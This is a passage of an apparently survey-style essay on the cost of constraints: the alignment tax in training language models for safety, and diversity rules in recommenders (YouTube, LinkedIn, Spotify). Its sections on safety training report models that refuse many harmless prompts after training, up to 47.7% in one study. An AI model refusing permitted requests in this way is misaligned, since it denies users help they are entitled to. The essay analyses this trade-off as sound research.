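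However, this argument concerns one company acting alone. If a law imposes the same constraint on every rival, dissatisfied users cannot avoid it by switching, and the company loses only those who stop using such products. The argument also assumes that users dislike the constraint. Most people prefer an email service with a spam filter, for example, and in such cases competition favours the constrained product.

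### The alignment tax in training

For AI models, this price is usually called the alignment tax. The LessWrong forum page *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one, including developers' time, computing power and lost performance. A tax of zero would leave nobody with a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and a total tax would make the aligned system useless.

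*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first study of the tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In 2022 OpenAI published results for InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The model did slightly worse on standard language tasks, which *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites as "minimal regressions". *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B. As training raised the model's reward, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

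Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three such models, all built on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one data set, DirectRefusal, every response had the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, each response began with long reasoning about the request.

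To measure harm, the researchers put 1,000 harmful prompts to each model and had a moderation model judge the answers. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The results for their main model, s1.1-32B, were:

| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
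| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by 59.6 points and accuracy by 30.9, which left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain cut harmful answers by 29.6 points and accuracy by 7.1. These figures are consistent with accuracy falling faster as more harm is removed. SafeChain lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of harm removed, while the further reduction to DirectRefusal's level lost 0.79 per point. The averages are rough, though, because AIME24 has only 30 questions, and SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three of them.

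Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but some of their results are hard to explain by a fixed trade-off. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, a trade-off with safety can't explain its loss of accuracy. DeepSeek's model lost only one point of accuracy after training on the same data, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the data did less damage there because another DeepSeek model had written it. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and leave open whether reinforcement learning would do the same harm.

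Xie and colleagues tested whether the safety data itself was causing the loss of accuracy. On a smaller model, s1.1-7B, training on the DirectRefusal data set lowered average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the data in its own words and trained it on that version instead, accuracy was 48.7%, and the average rate of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original data. So about three quarters of the loss came from how the examples were written. With another data set, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse without losing much of what it knows.

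These results support *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. They also show how the measured tax differs from the price in the proof. The proof compares the best possible model under the constraint with the best possible model without it. Huang and colleagues compared a model before and after one training recipe, and a better recipe could have lost less.

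### A geometric definition of the tax

Young set out to define the tax mathematically. A language model represents text as vectors, long lists of numbers that serve as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety, so shifting the vectors that way makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which it improves fastest. Alignment training shifts the vectors by a total distance of at most B. The gain in safety, ΔS, is the part of the shift along the safety direction, and the change in capability, ΔC, is the part along the capability direction.

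If the angle between the two directions is α, the most safety available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

This curve is an arc of an ellipse, and Young proves that a shift exists that reaches each point on it. At an angle of 120°, the two directions partly oppose each other, so shifting the model straight along the safety direction gains B in safety but loses 0.5B in capability. Keeping capability constant still allows a safety gain of 0.87B. Giving up 0.25B of capability raises that gain to 0.96B, and giving up another 0.25B adds only 0.04B more. Most of the available safety gain therefore requires no loss of capability, but the loss required for each further gain rises steeply near the maximum.

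Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the span of the capability directions. For a single capability this is cos² α, or 0.25 in the example. The safety available without reducing capability is B√(1 − τ), which equals the full budget B when τ is zero.

The definition is flawed because squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60° and 120° have the same tax rate, but the shift towards safety raises capability by 0.5B at 60° and lowers it by 0.5B at 120°. Young describes small angles as the hard case, in which each gain in safety reduces capability by almost as much. By the formula, however, safety and capability rise together at small angles and conflict only above 90°. Even at 120°, a different shift improves both by 0.5B. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but not whether improving one harms the other.

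Young's second result splits the tax rate into two parts. The first comes from the tasks themselves and remains however large the model gets. The second arises because a model has to pack many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. Under random packing, the second part is about m/d, where m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions it is 0.1, and doubling the dimensions halves it. Young's example of the first part is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation, such as predicting a reader's objections. If so, making the model larger will not separate the two.

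These results depend on strong assumptions. Safety and capabilities have to correspond to straight directions, and the shift has to be small enough that those directions don't move. The formula also requires that developers have found the right safety direction. The results concern average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. Young reports no experiments but proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes to see where it levels off.

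### Ways to lower the tax

Lin and colleagues tried a simple remedy: averaging a model's parameters from before alignment (θ₀) and after it (θ), to get (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ with a between 0 and 1. This gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods they compared, including stopping training early and penalising changes to the parameters, but it still gave up some reward to recover the lost abilities. They did better by choosing a separate ratio for each third of the network's layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open assistant, this raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Since all three scores rose together, the aligned model was not on the frontier to begin with. They acknowledge that their method reduces the alignment tax without eliminating it. The win rate also measures how much a judge likes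 the answers, not whether the model turns down dangerous requests.

A second approach restricts safety training to changes that leave other abilities intact. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code through a model and recorded the inputs K to each layer. A layer with weights W turns K into WK. If training changes the weights by Δ and ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output for those examples stays the same. The method removes the part of every safety update that would make ΔK nonzero.

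On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where the win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Ordinary preference training for safety instead lowered mathematics accuracy to 62.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and the AlpacaEval win rate barely changed.

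However, when Niu and colleagues protected more abilities by recording 2,000 examples instead of 500, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because fewer directions remained open to safety training. None of their 14 benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, so the method could increase these refusals without the results showing it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in *SAVeR²*. Their method compares the update that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning, and intervenes only when the two conflict. For example, if the reasoning update points along (1, 0) and the safety update is (−0.6, 0.8), the method removes the −0.6 and keeps (0, 0.8). The model still gets safer but, to a first approximation, loses no reasoning ability. On a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the average safety score rose from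 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8.

By those figures the tax had almost vanished, but the model now refused 47.7% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Additional training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3% but also lowered safety on two tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. Judging by the safety scores, the 92.8 belongs to the version that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. Such prompts are much less common in ordinary use than in a test, but a model's skill at mathematics doesn't help someone whose harmless question it refuses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, usefulness and users' preferences together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and the refusals of harmless prompts are a good reason to do so.

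Kim and colleagues build safety into the preference data. Their method, SafeDPO, uses pairs of answers in which annotators have marked the more helpful one and labelled each as safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method reverses the preference so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. Five annotators rated answers to 100 test questions. Safety rose from 0.43 before this training to 0.94, and helpfulness fell from 0.87 to 0.50. Many of the questions were dangerous, so the developers wanted some of that fall, because a refusal to help with a crime is unhelpful to the person asking. The ratings aren't enough to determine how much of the fall came from harmless questions.

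A separate test with 250 harmless and 200 dangerous prompts gives the best evidence that each further gain in safety brings more needless refusals than the last. A version trained only for helpfulness refused none of the harmless prompts, but only 14.5% of its answers to the dangerous ones were harmless. P-SACPO, an earlier safety method, raised that figure to 84.5% while refusing 1.2% of the harmless prompts, either fully or in part. SafeDPO reached 100% and refused 12.4%. The first 70 points of safety thus added 1.2 points of needless refusals, and the last 15.5 added another 11.2, about 40 times as many per point. These are three different training methods, and a better one might reach 100% with fewer refusals. Kim and colleagues think the hard ban on unsafe answers is responsible, because it makes a model cautious about any request that looks like a dangerous one.

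## The case that a well-chosen constraint costs little

If each gain in safety or variety reduces satisfaction more than the one before, the first gains reduce it the least. Elementary calculus suggests that they hardly reduce it at all.

### Why small shifts lose so little

Suppose that the users of a feed are most satisfied when half of the posts are about sport, and that satisfaction falls smoothly on either side. This is an interior maximum, meaning that the developers could move the share up or down from there. The slope of the satisfaction curve at that point is zero. Otherwise a small move one way or the other would raise satisfaction, and the point wouldn't be the maximum. After a shift of h from the best value x*, satisfaction U is approximately

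U(x* + h) ≈ U(x*) + U′(x*) · h + ½ · U″(x*) · h²

where U′ is the slope and U″ is the curvature, which is negative at a smooth peak like this one. Since the slope is zero, the middle term disappears and the loss is about ½ · |U″| · h². If moving the share of sport by 10 percentage points lowers satisfaction by 0.5%, the formula gives these losses:

| Shift in the share of sport | Loss of satisfaction | Shadow price (loss per further point) |
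|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 points | 2% | 0.2% |
| 40 points | 8% | 0.4% |

A shift of 40 points gives other topics four times as much extra space as a shift of 10 points, but the loss in satisfaction is sixteen times as large. The marginal loss still rises as the constraint tightens, but it starts from zero, so a modest amount of variety reduces satisfaction very little.

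Constraints that push in the same direction lose this advantage, because their shifts add up before being squared. A rule that moves the share of sport by 4 points lowers satisfaction by 0.08%. Ten such rules move it by 40 points and lower satisfaction by 8%, compared with only about 0.8% if the ten rules affected unrelated features of the feed. A company that tests each rule on its own could therefore badly underestimate their combined effect.

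The slope is zero only for the quantity the developers have maximised. A feed tuned for clicks may be some way from the point where users are most satisfied, so even a small shift can noticeably raise or lower their satisfaction.

### Near-ties in ranked lists

A ranked list changes by whole items, so it has no slope, but the same pattern appears when many items have similar scores. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, write the value of a list as

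U = Σ v(j) · u(j), summed over positions j

where u(j) is the relevance of the item in position j and v(j) is the amount of attention that position gets. A common choice for v(j) is 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives the first five positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Replacing an item then costs the gap between the two scores times the weight of the position. In the five-slot feed, replacing the last sports item, which scores 9.2, with another item that scores 9.0 costs 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 0.3% of the list's value.

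Singh and Joachims ranked six job applicants, three men and three women, whose chances of suiting an employer differed by at most five percentage points. Sorting by relevance put the men in the top three places. Requiring equal average exposure for men and women lowered the list's value from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. This constraint is meant to ensure fairness to applicants rather than variety for the employer, but the effect of swapping items on the list's value is calculated the same way.

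Large catalogues make near-ties common. Suppose the lowest-scoring sports posts in a long feed are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on above the cut-off, and the highest-scoring posts on other topics are the same amounts below it. Swapping the closest pair lowers the feed's total score by 0.02, the next swap lowers it by 0.04, and so on. Five swaps lower the total by 0.30, ten by 1.10 and twenty by 4.20, so doubling the number of swaps roughly quadruples the loss. With ten times as many candidates, the gaps between scores would be a tenth as large, and so would the loss from any given number of swaps.

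Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, traced such a curve on real data. They built a recommender that suggests new computer science papers to researchers, and tested it on samples of 200 papers and 500 researchers. They scored a paper's value to a researcher by its similarity to that person's earlier papers. The constraint required every paper to gain a minimum value from its readers, and they measured how much the worst-off reader lost as a result. That loss stayed fairly low until the minimum reached about 90% of the highest possible level, then rose steeply. The study measured textual similarity rather than satisfaction, although similarity did help predict which papers people went on to cite.

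### The optimiser's curse

A company that uses its recommender's scores to calculate how much a constraint reduces user satisfaction will often overstate the loss. The scores are estimates, and items rank at the top partly because they are good and partly because the system overestimated them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than they expected.

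*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two adverts, each with a true click rate of 0.5. The system estimates each rate independently as 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, and shows the advert with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the advert shown has an average estimate of 0.55. If a rule forces the system to show the second advert every time, the average estimate falls to 0.5. This looks like a loss of 0.05, or 9% of clicks, but the real loss is zero because both adverts have the same true click rate.

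When items do differ in value, the scores exaggerate the difference. Suppose the true values of posts follow a bell curve with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the scores have the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in the scores is then noise, and the best guess at a post's true value is halfway between its score and 7. A sports post that scores 9 is worth about 8, and a science post that scores 8.4 is worth about 7.7. Replacing the sports post with the science post loses about 0.3, half the 0.6 gap between their scores.

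The exaggeration shrinks when the true gaps between options are large compared with the estimation errors. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 for three options whose true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper reported 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation mistake. On real advertising data, Fan and colleagues found that a neural network overestimated clicks on the adverts it selected by more than 3% unless they corrected it. An error of that size could exceed the loss from a modest diversity rule.

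The scores can also understate the loss if the system has less data on the replacements. A recommender that has rarely shown science posts has noisier estimates for them. If three quarters of the variance in their scores is noise, the science post that scores 8.4 is worth only about 7.35, and the real loss is 0.65. Some recommenders avoid much of the problem by discounting uncertain estimates before ranking. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that when Jeunen and Goethals did this, disappointment fell consistently and click rates could rise significantly.

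### Where the argument fails

The formula for small shifts describes the curve only near its peak. It gives a loss of 12.5% for a feed with no sport, but the true loss could be far larger if sports fans left.

The argument also fails when the maximum lies at a boundary. Users are best off when an assistant answers all of their harmless requests, which is the most it can answer. If the requests are equally valuable, refusing 1% of them loses 1% of the value of harmless use, and refusing 2% loses 2%. The marginal loss is constant from the first needless refusal, so a low rate of false positives doesn't cause a disproportionately small loss, as a small change to a feed's mix of topics does.

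Recommenders have the same problem when all users want the same thing. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, all users strongly prefer the same one of two items, so the best policy is to recommend it every time. Each percentage point of recommendations that a rule shifts to the other item lowers users' value by about one percentage point. If half the users prefer each item, treating the items equally doesn't lower users' value. In the preprint data, the loss was likewise larger among researchers with similar interests.

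A constraint also lowers a list's value more when few of the candidates are nearly tied. Suppose three of the six job applicants had almost no chance of suiting the employer. Singh and Joachims point out that the equal-exposure rule would produce the same rankings as before, because it doesn't depend on relevance. By their formula, the list would lose about 21% of its value instead of 0.4%. A shortage of near-ties is more likely in a specialised search or a small catalogue than on the home page of a large video site.

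The loss is also large for people who want exactly what the constraint removes. For someone who opens a news app on election night only to read the results, the ideal feed is all election stories. A cap of three stories per topic removes most of what that person came for, while other readers may barely notice it.

New users may also lose more than the scores indicate. A recommender that knows nothing about them may assume they have average tastes, so they appear to have no strong preferences. A rule that guarantees exposure for unpopular items can then assign those items to new users with little apparent loss of satisfaction. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in theory, such a rule can make new users lose almost all the benefit of recommendations when the system guesses their tastes wrongly. In their data on preprint recommendations, however, the rule didn't increase the harm from wrong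 guesses on average, because recommendations for these users were already poor.

### Lagrange multipliers

A constraint is cheap only if the system complies in the cheapest way. Some methods for reducing the alignment tax pursue this by steering safety training away from changes that damage other abilities. For recommenders, a common tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that the software adjusts until the output just meets the constraint. The system maximises U + λ · (g − c), where g is the current level of variety and c is the minimum. *LWGR* (2026) uses a multiplier to keep a recommender from becoming worse than a reference model during training. The software alternates between improving the model with λ fixed and updating λ. For a minimum level of variety, the update is

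λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − g))

where η is the step size. If variety is too low, λ rises, and if there is more than enough, λ falls, though never below zero.

Suppose a rule requires the sports feed to shift by 20 points (0.2), and η is 0.5. The loss from a shift of h is h²/2, so the best shift for any value of the multiplier λ is h = λ. At λ = 0 the feed doesn't shift, and the shortfall of 0.2 raises λ to 0.1. The feed then shifts by 10 points, and the remaining shortfall raises λ to 0.15, then to 0.175, and so on towards 0.2. At λ = 0.2 the feed just meets the requirement, with a loss of 2%. This value of λ is also the shadow price, which means that each additional point of shift would add 0.2% to the loss. If the feed had been varied enough from the start, λ would have stayed at zero and the feed would not have changed.

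*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn allocates hundreds of marketing items among tens of millions of users, using one multiplier for each platform-wide limit. Once the multipliers are set, the software can choose items for each user separately. When conditions are stable, reusing the previous period's multipliers still achieves over 99% of the best possible result. In an A/B test, the new system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2%, but it also estimated the effects of messages in a new way, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of the multipliers.

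Platform-wide constraints can reduce satisfaction much less than rules for each user, because the software can meet them wherever the loss is smallest. Suppose a platform must show two science posts in total to a casual reader and a devoted sports fan. The casual reader loses 0.1 points of satisfaction from the first science post and 0.3 from the second, while the fan loses 3 from each. A rule that each user must see one post causes a total loss of 3.1, but a platform-wide rule lets the software show both to the casual reader, for a loss of 0.4. This is a sensible way to give new creators an audience, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to stop anyone's feed from being all sport.

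Spotify has tested a multiplier that changes while the software builds a playlist. In the method of Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, tracks from a designated group get a bonus of λ, and after each choice the software sets

λ = e^(−η · (designated tracks so far − designated tracks due so far))

If a playlist of ten tracks should contain two designated ones, the target is 0.2 designated tracks per position. With η = 1, choosing a designated track first cuts λ from 1 to 0.45, and each ordinary track after that raises it by 22%.

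In a test on about a million users, this method raised the designated tracks' share of listening by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% for a fixed bonus. It didn't reduce the total minutes played, and it raised the skip rate by 0.16%, compared with 0.42% for the fixed bonus. The fixed bonus therefore caused more skipping than was needed to promote those tracks. Moor and colleagues say their method improved on the fixed bonus without reducing user satisfaction, but they measured minutes and skips rather than asking listeners. They also don't say what the designated tracks were, so the result may not apply to a diversity or safety rule.

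A weighted sum of several constraints can hide a violation. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) shows that greatly exceeding one target can compensate for missing another. If both multipliers are 1, a list that exceeds its variety target by 0.3 and misses its safety target by 0.1 gets a net bonus of 0.2. A separate veto prevents this. *AutoLR* (2026), a system in which AI agents propose changes to a recommender, rejects any change that breaks a protected limit, even if it ranks highly on the main score.

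Multipliers that only adjust the scores of individual items have another limitation. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that scoring items one by one can miss the best trade-offs for goals that depend on the whole list, such as variety. Searching through possible rankings instead is intractable except in very simple settings.

### Automated Constraint Targeting

The right weights also change over time. YouTube's engineers found that unrelated changes to their model, such as a new architecture, kept shifting secondary metrics they wanted to hold steady. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced fixed weights with ones the software recalculates to meet each target while changing the primary objective as little as possible. The same change of architecture moved a secondary metric by 13.15% under the old system and 1.46% under the new one.

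Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT), which Chang and colleagues at Google described in September 2025, looks for the smallest adjustment that restores every guardrail, meaning the minimum level the company sets for a secondary metric. It solves

minimise w₁² + … + wₙ² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every metric i

Here wᵢ is the weight that the ranking formula gives to metric i, W is the full set of weights, Sᵢ(W) is the metric's resulting level, and εᵢ is its guardrail. Setting every weight to zero gives the original ranking, so small weights keep the feed close to it. The argument about small shifts gives a reason to square the weights, since the loss in the main score grows roughly with the square of the weight near the original ranking.

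The software starts with all weights at zero and works through the metrics in small groups. For each group, it tries a grid of candidate weights while holding the other groups' weights constant. Among the combinations that pass all the group's guardrails, it keeps the one with the smallest sum of squares. With six metrics and ten candidate values for each, a joint search would test a million combinations, while three groups of two would require 300 and handling each metric separately would require 60. YouTube handles each metric separately because its guardrail metrics have little correlation with each other. When the engineers reversed the order of two metrics, the weight they compared stayed the same.

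To estimate Sᵢ(W) without a live test of every candidate, ACT uses the randomly paired videos that YouTube shows for a small fraction of requests. The winner of each pair is the video that the candidate weights would rank higher:

Ŝᵢ(W) = average of sᵢ(winner) over all pairs

If the metric is likes, sᵢ is 1 when the user liked the video and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the guardrail is a like rate of 5% and the winners under the original ranking average 4.6%. In one pair, video A scores 0.60 and has a predicted like rate of 2%, while video B scores 0.55 and has a predicted like rate of 8%. If the formula adds the predicted rate times a weight of 1, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.63, so B becomes the winner. If a weight of 1 switches enough winners to raise the average to 5% and the next lower weight on the grid doesn't, ACT sets the weight to 1. This changes the winner only in pairs whose original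 scores were close. The software repeats the process regularly, for example every day, and calculates separate weights for the live system and for each experiment. If the original ranking already meets a guardrail, the weight stays at zero.

Chang and colleagues altered YouTube's model in a way known to lower a secondary metric, then tested ACT on it. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT, which is still more than the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. Another metric, which governs the ranking of different video formats, changed by 0.39% with a fixed weight. With ACT it changed by 0.03%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

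These results show that ACT can largely restore a guardrail, but not that the loss in satisfaction is small. Chang and colleagues give no figure for the effect on the primary objective, which is predicted long-term satisfaction. The smallest weights also don't guarantee the smallest loss, because if two metrics have different scales, a weight of 0.1 on one may reorder far more of the feed than a weight of 1 on the other. Wu and colleagues' earlier method handles this better because it multiplies each weight by the predicted reward before squaring, and so minimises the change in the ranking score itself.

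## The case that the loss is in the metric and not in users' satisfaction

Multipliers and automatic weights keep a recommender's main score as high as its constraints allow. Users benefit from that only if the score rises and falls with their satisfaction, and some researchers argue that it often doesn't. On this view, a diversity rule can lower accuracy while more users find something they want, and a safety rule can lower time spent while users get more out of each visit. Two mathematical models support this argument, one about how few items people use and the other about impulses they regret.

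### Users need only a few of the items they see

Search engines traditionally sort documents by the probability that each one is relevant. Chen and Karger point out in *Less is More* (2006) that this order provably maximises the number of relevant documents near the top, but isn't always best for someone who needs only a few of them.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, build a model of recommendation on the same idea. Every item belongs to one type, such as comedy or action. On each visit the user is in the mood for exactly one type, and p(t) is the probability that it is type t. The recommender knows these probabilities but not the mood. The user dislikes every item of the wrong type, and likes the i-th item of the right type with probability q(t, i), independently of the others. The expected number of items on the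 list that the user likes is

hits = Σ p(t) · Σ q(t, i)

where the first sum runs over types and the second over the listed items of each type. Accuracy is this number divided by the length of the list.

But people usually watch one film in an evening or eat at one restaurant. For a user who will consume only one item, what matters is whether the list contains at least one they like. The probability of that is

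P(at least one) = 1 − Σ p(t) · Π (1 − q(t, i))

The product is the chance that someone in the mood for type t dislikes every item of that type on the list. If the list has no items of that type, the product equals 1.

Suppose a service has room for three films. The user wants type A with probability 0.7 and type B with probability 0.3, and each film of the wanted type suits them with probability 0.5.

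| List | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Expected films enjoyed with time for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A | 1.05 | 61% | 0.96 |
| 2 A, 1 B | 0.85 | 67.5% | 0.85 |
| 1 A, 2 B | 0.65 | 57.5% | 0.65 |
| 3 B | 0.45 | 26% | 0.41 |

Replacing the third A film with a B film lowers accuracy by 19% but raises the chance of satisfying the user by 10%. The third A film helps only if the user wants A, dislikes the first two films and likes the third, which happens 8.75% of the time (0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5). The B film helps whenever the user wants B and likes it, which happens 15% of the time. Accuracy still falls because it includes every hit from the third A film, even when the user has already found something to watch.

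Some metrics designed to reward variety have the same flaw. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) examines a common type, which scores a list separately for each thing a user might want, then averages the scores by how many users want it. In the example, users who want A get 1.5 expected hits from three A films and users who want B get none, so the average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.05, the same as before. Takehi and colleagues prove that the two figures always match when a list's score is a simple sum or average over its items. They propose instead to measure how badly a list serves the worst-served fraction of users. If that fraction is 30%, the figure for three A films reflects only the users who want B, who find nothing.

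### How varied the best list is

If every item of the wanted type has the same chance q of suiting the user, the most accurate list contains only the likeliest type, however long it is. Peng and colleagues prove that the list with the best chance of at least one hit approaches equal shares of every type as it gets longer. With two types, each added item multiplies the remaining chance of failure for its type by 1 − q. The best list keeps the two chances of failure roughly equal:

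p(A) · (1 − q)^n(A) ≈ p(B) · (1 − q)^n(B)

so that

n(A) − n(B) ≈ ln(p(A)/p(B)) / ln(1/(1 − q))

In the example this is 1.2 for a list of any length, so the best list has two A films out of three, six out of ten, and 51 out of 100.

Types of item that are less likely to satisfy the people who want them get more space. In a long list, the share of type t is proportional to 1/ln(1/(1 − q(t))), where q(t) is the chance that a given item of type t suits someone who wants that type. Peng and colleagues call this result the milk and ice cream theorem. Shoppers buy milk more often than ice cream, but supermarkets give ice cream more room because people are fussier about it. If any given milk suits 90% of milk buyers and any given ice cream suits 30% of ice cream buyers, ice cream gets 87% of a long shelf, regardless of how many people want each.

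These results assume that the recommender doesn't run out of good items. Peng and colleagues also let quality decline within each type, so that the i-th item suits the user with probability q(t) · (i + β)^−α. Here β controls how steeply quality falls at first, and α controls how fast it falls further down. In the most accurate long list, each type's share is then proportional to (p(t) · q(t))^(1/α). If the two types are equally good, the share of A is 84% at α = 0.5, 70% at α = 1 and 60% at α = 2. Above α = 1, the list with the best chance of a hit has the same proportions as the most accurate list, so forcing a different mix lowers both accuracy and satisfaction. Peng and colleagues consider such a steep decline extreme, because even an infinitely long list might then contain nothing the user likes.

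The best mix also depends on how much good items differ in value. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of the paper, replace the yes-or-no question of whether an item suits the user with a range of values. For a user who consumes a fixed number of items, the best long list has these proportions:

| Values of items of the wanted type | Share of each type is proportional to | Share of A |
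|---|---|---|
| Suitable or not, with equal odds for every item | the same for all types | 50% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | √p | 60% |
| Exponential distribution | p | 70% |
| Pareto distribution with exponent 2 | p² | 84% |

The exponential case gives the same proportions as Steck's calibration rule. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so a few items are worth far more than the rest. One more A film could then be much better than all the others, which leaves less reason to switch to B. A rule requiring equal shares would reduce satisfaction there.

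### Tests on books and videos

Peng and colleagues tested the model on tastes that don't fall into neat types, using records from the book site GoodReads. For each of 206 readers, they took ten books from the person's history and built two lists of recommendations. One had the best average match to the ten books, and the other contained the closest match to each. They then drew a different book from the reader's history to represent the reader's current mood. The first list matched that book better on average, but the second contained the better single match. The result supports the arithmetic but isn't direct evidence of satisfaction, because the researchers calculated value from the similarity between books and assumed that each reader wanted only one.

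YouTube has tested the idea on live users. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that fills the page from the top and assumes that a viewer will watch at most one video on it. After placing each video, the software lowers the estimated probability that the viewer wants that kind, as if they had rejected the video. In the three-film example, the probability that the user wants A falls from 70% to 54% after one rejected A film and to 37% after two, so the third place goes to B.

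Wang and colleagues applied the method to videos from channels the viewer had watched before and to videos from new ones. A measure of enjoyment that combines time spent, surveys and checks on content quality rose by 0.09%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.05%. When the engineers increased the strength of the diversity setting from 0.005 to 0.04, the predicted relevance of the recommended videos fell steadily, but the gain in daily users peaked at around 0.02 and then shrank. Up to that point, treating relevance as satisfaction would have suggested a loss even though more people were coming back. The gains are small, and the company didn't disclose how long the test ran, but the number of daily users is better evidence than a relevance score because it doesn't depend on the model's own predictions.

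### Impulses that users don't endorse

Accuracy can mislead even when users know what they want and act on it. Engagement can also mislead because people sometimes keep scrolling when they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating a whole bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the bowl because a guest emptied it may make the guest worse off. The paper's model assumes that the platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour.

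In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side moves on to the next with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and the user doesn't stop to consider leaving. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability s. Each item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the user's net benefit, B, are

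T = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

B = (v − W)/(1 − s) − W · m/(1 − m)

The first term in each formula comes from the items the user wanted, and the second from those they viewed after losing interest. The user's reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and chooses not to if B would be negative.

Suppose W = 1 and s = 0.5. The table compares content that has a constant value of 3 per item to content whose value rises with its moreishness.

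| Moreishness | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit if v = 3 | Net benefit if v = 2 + 4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 4.4 |
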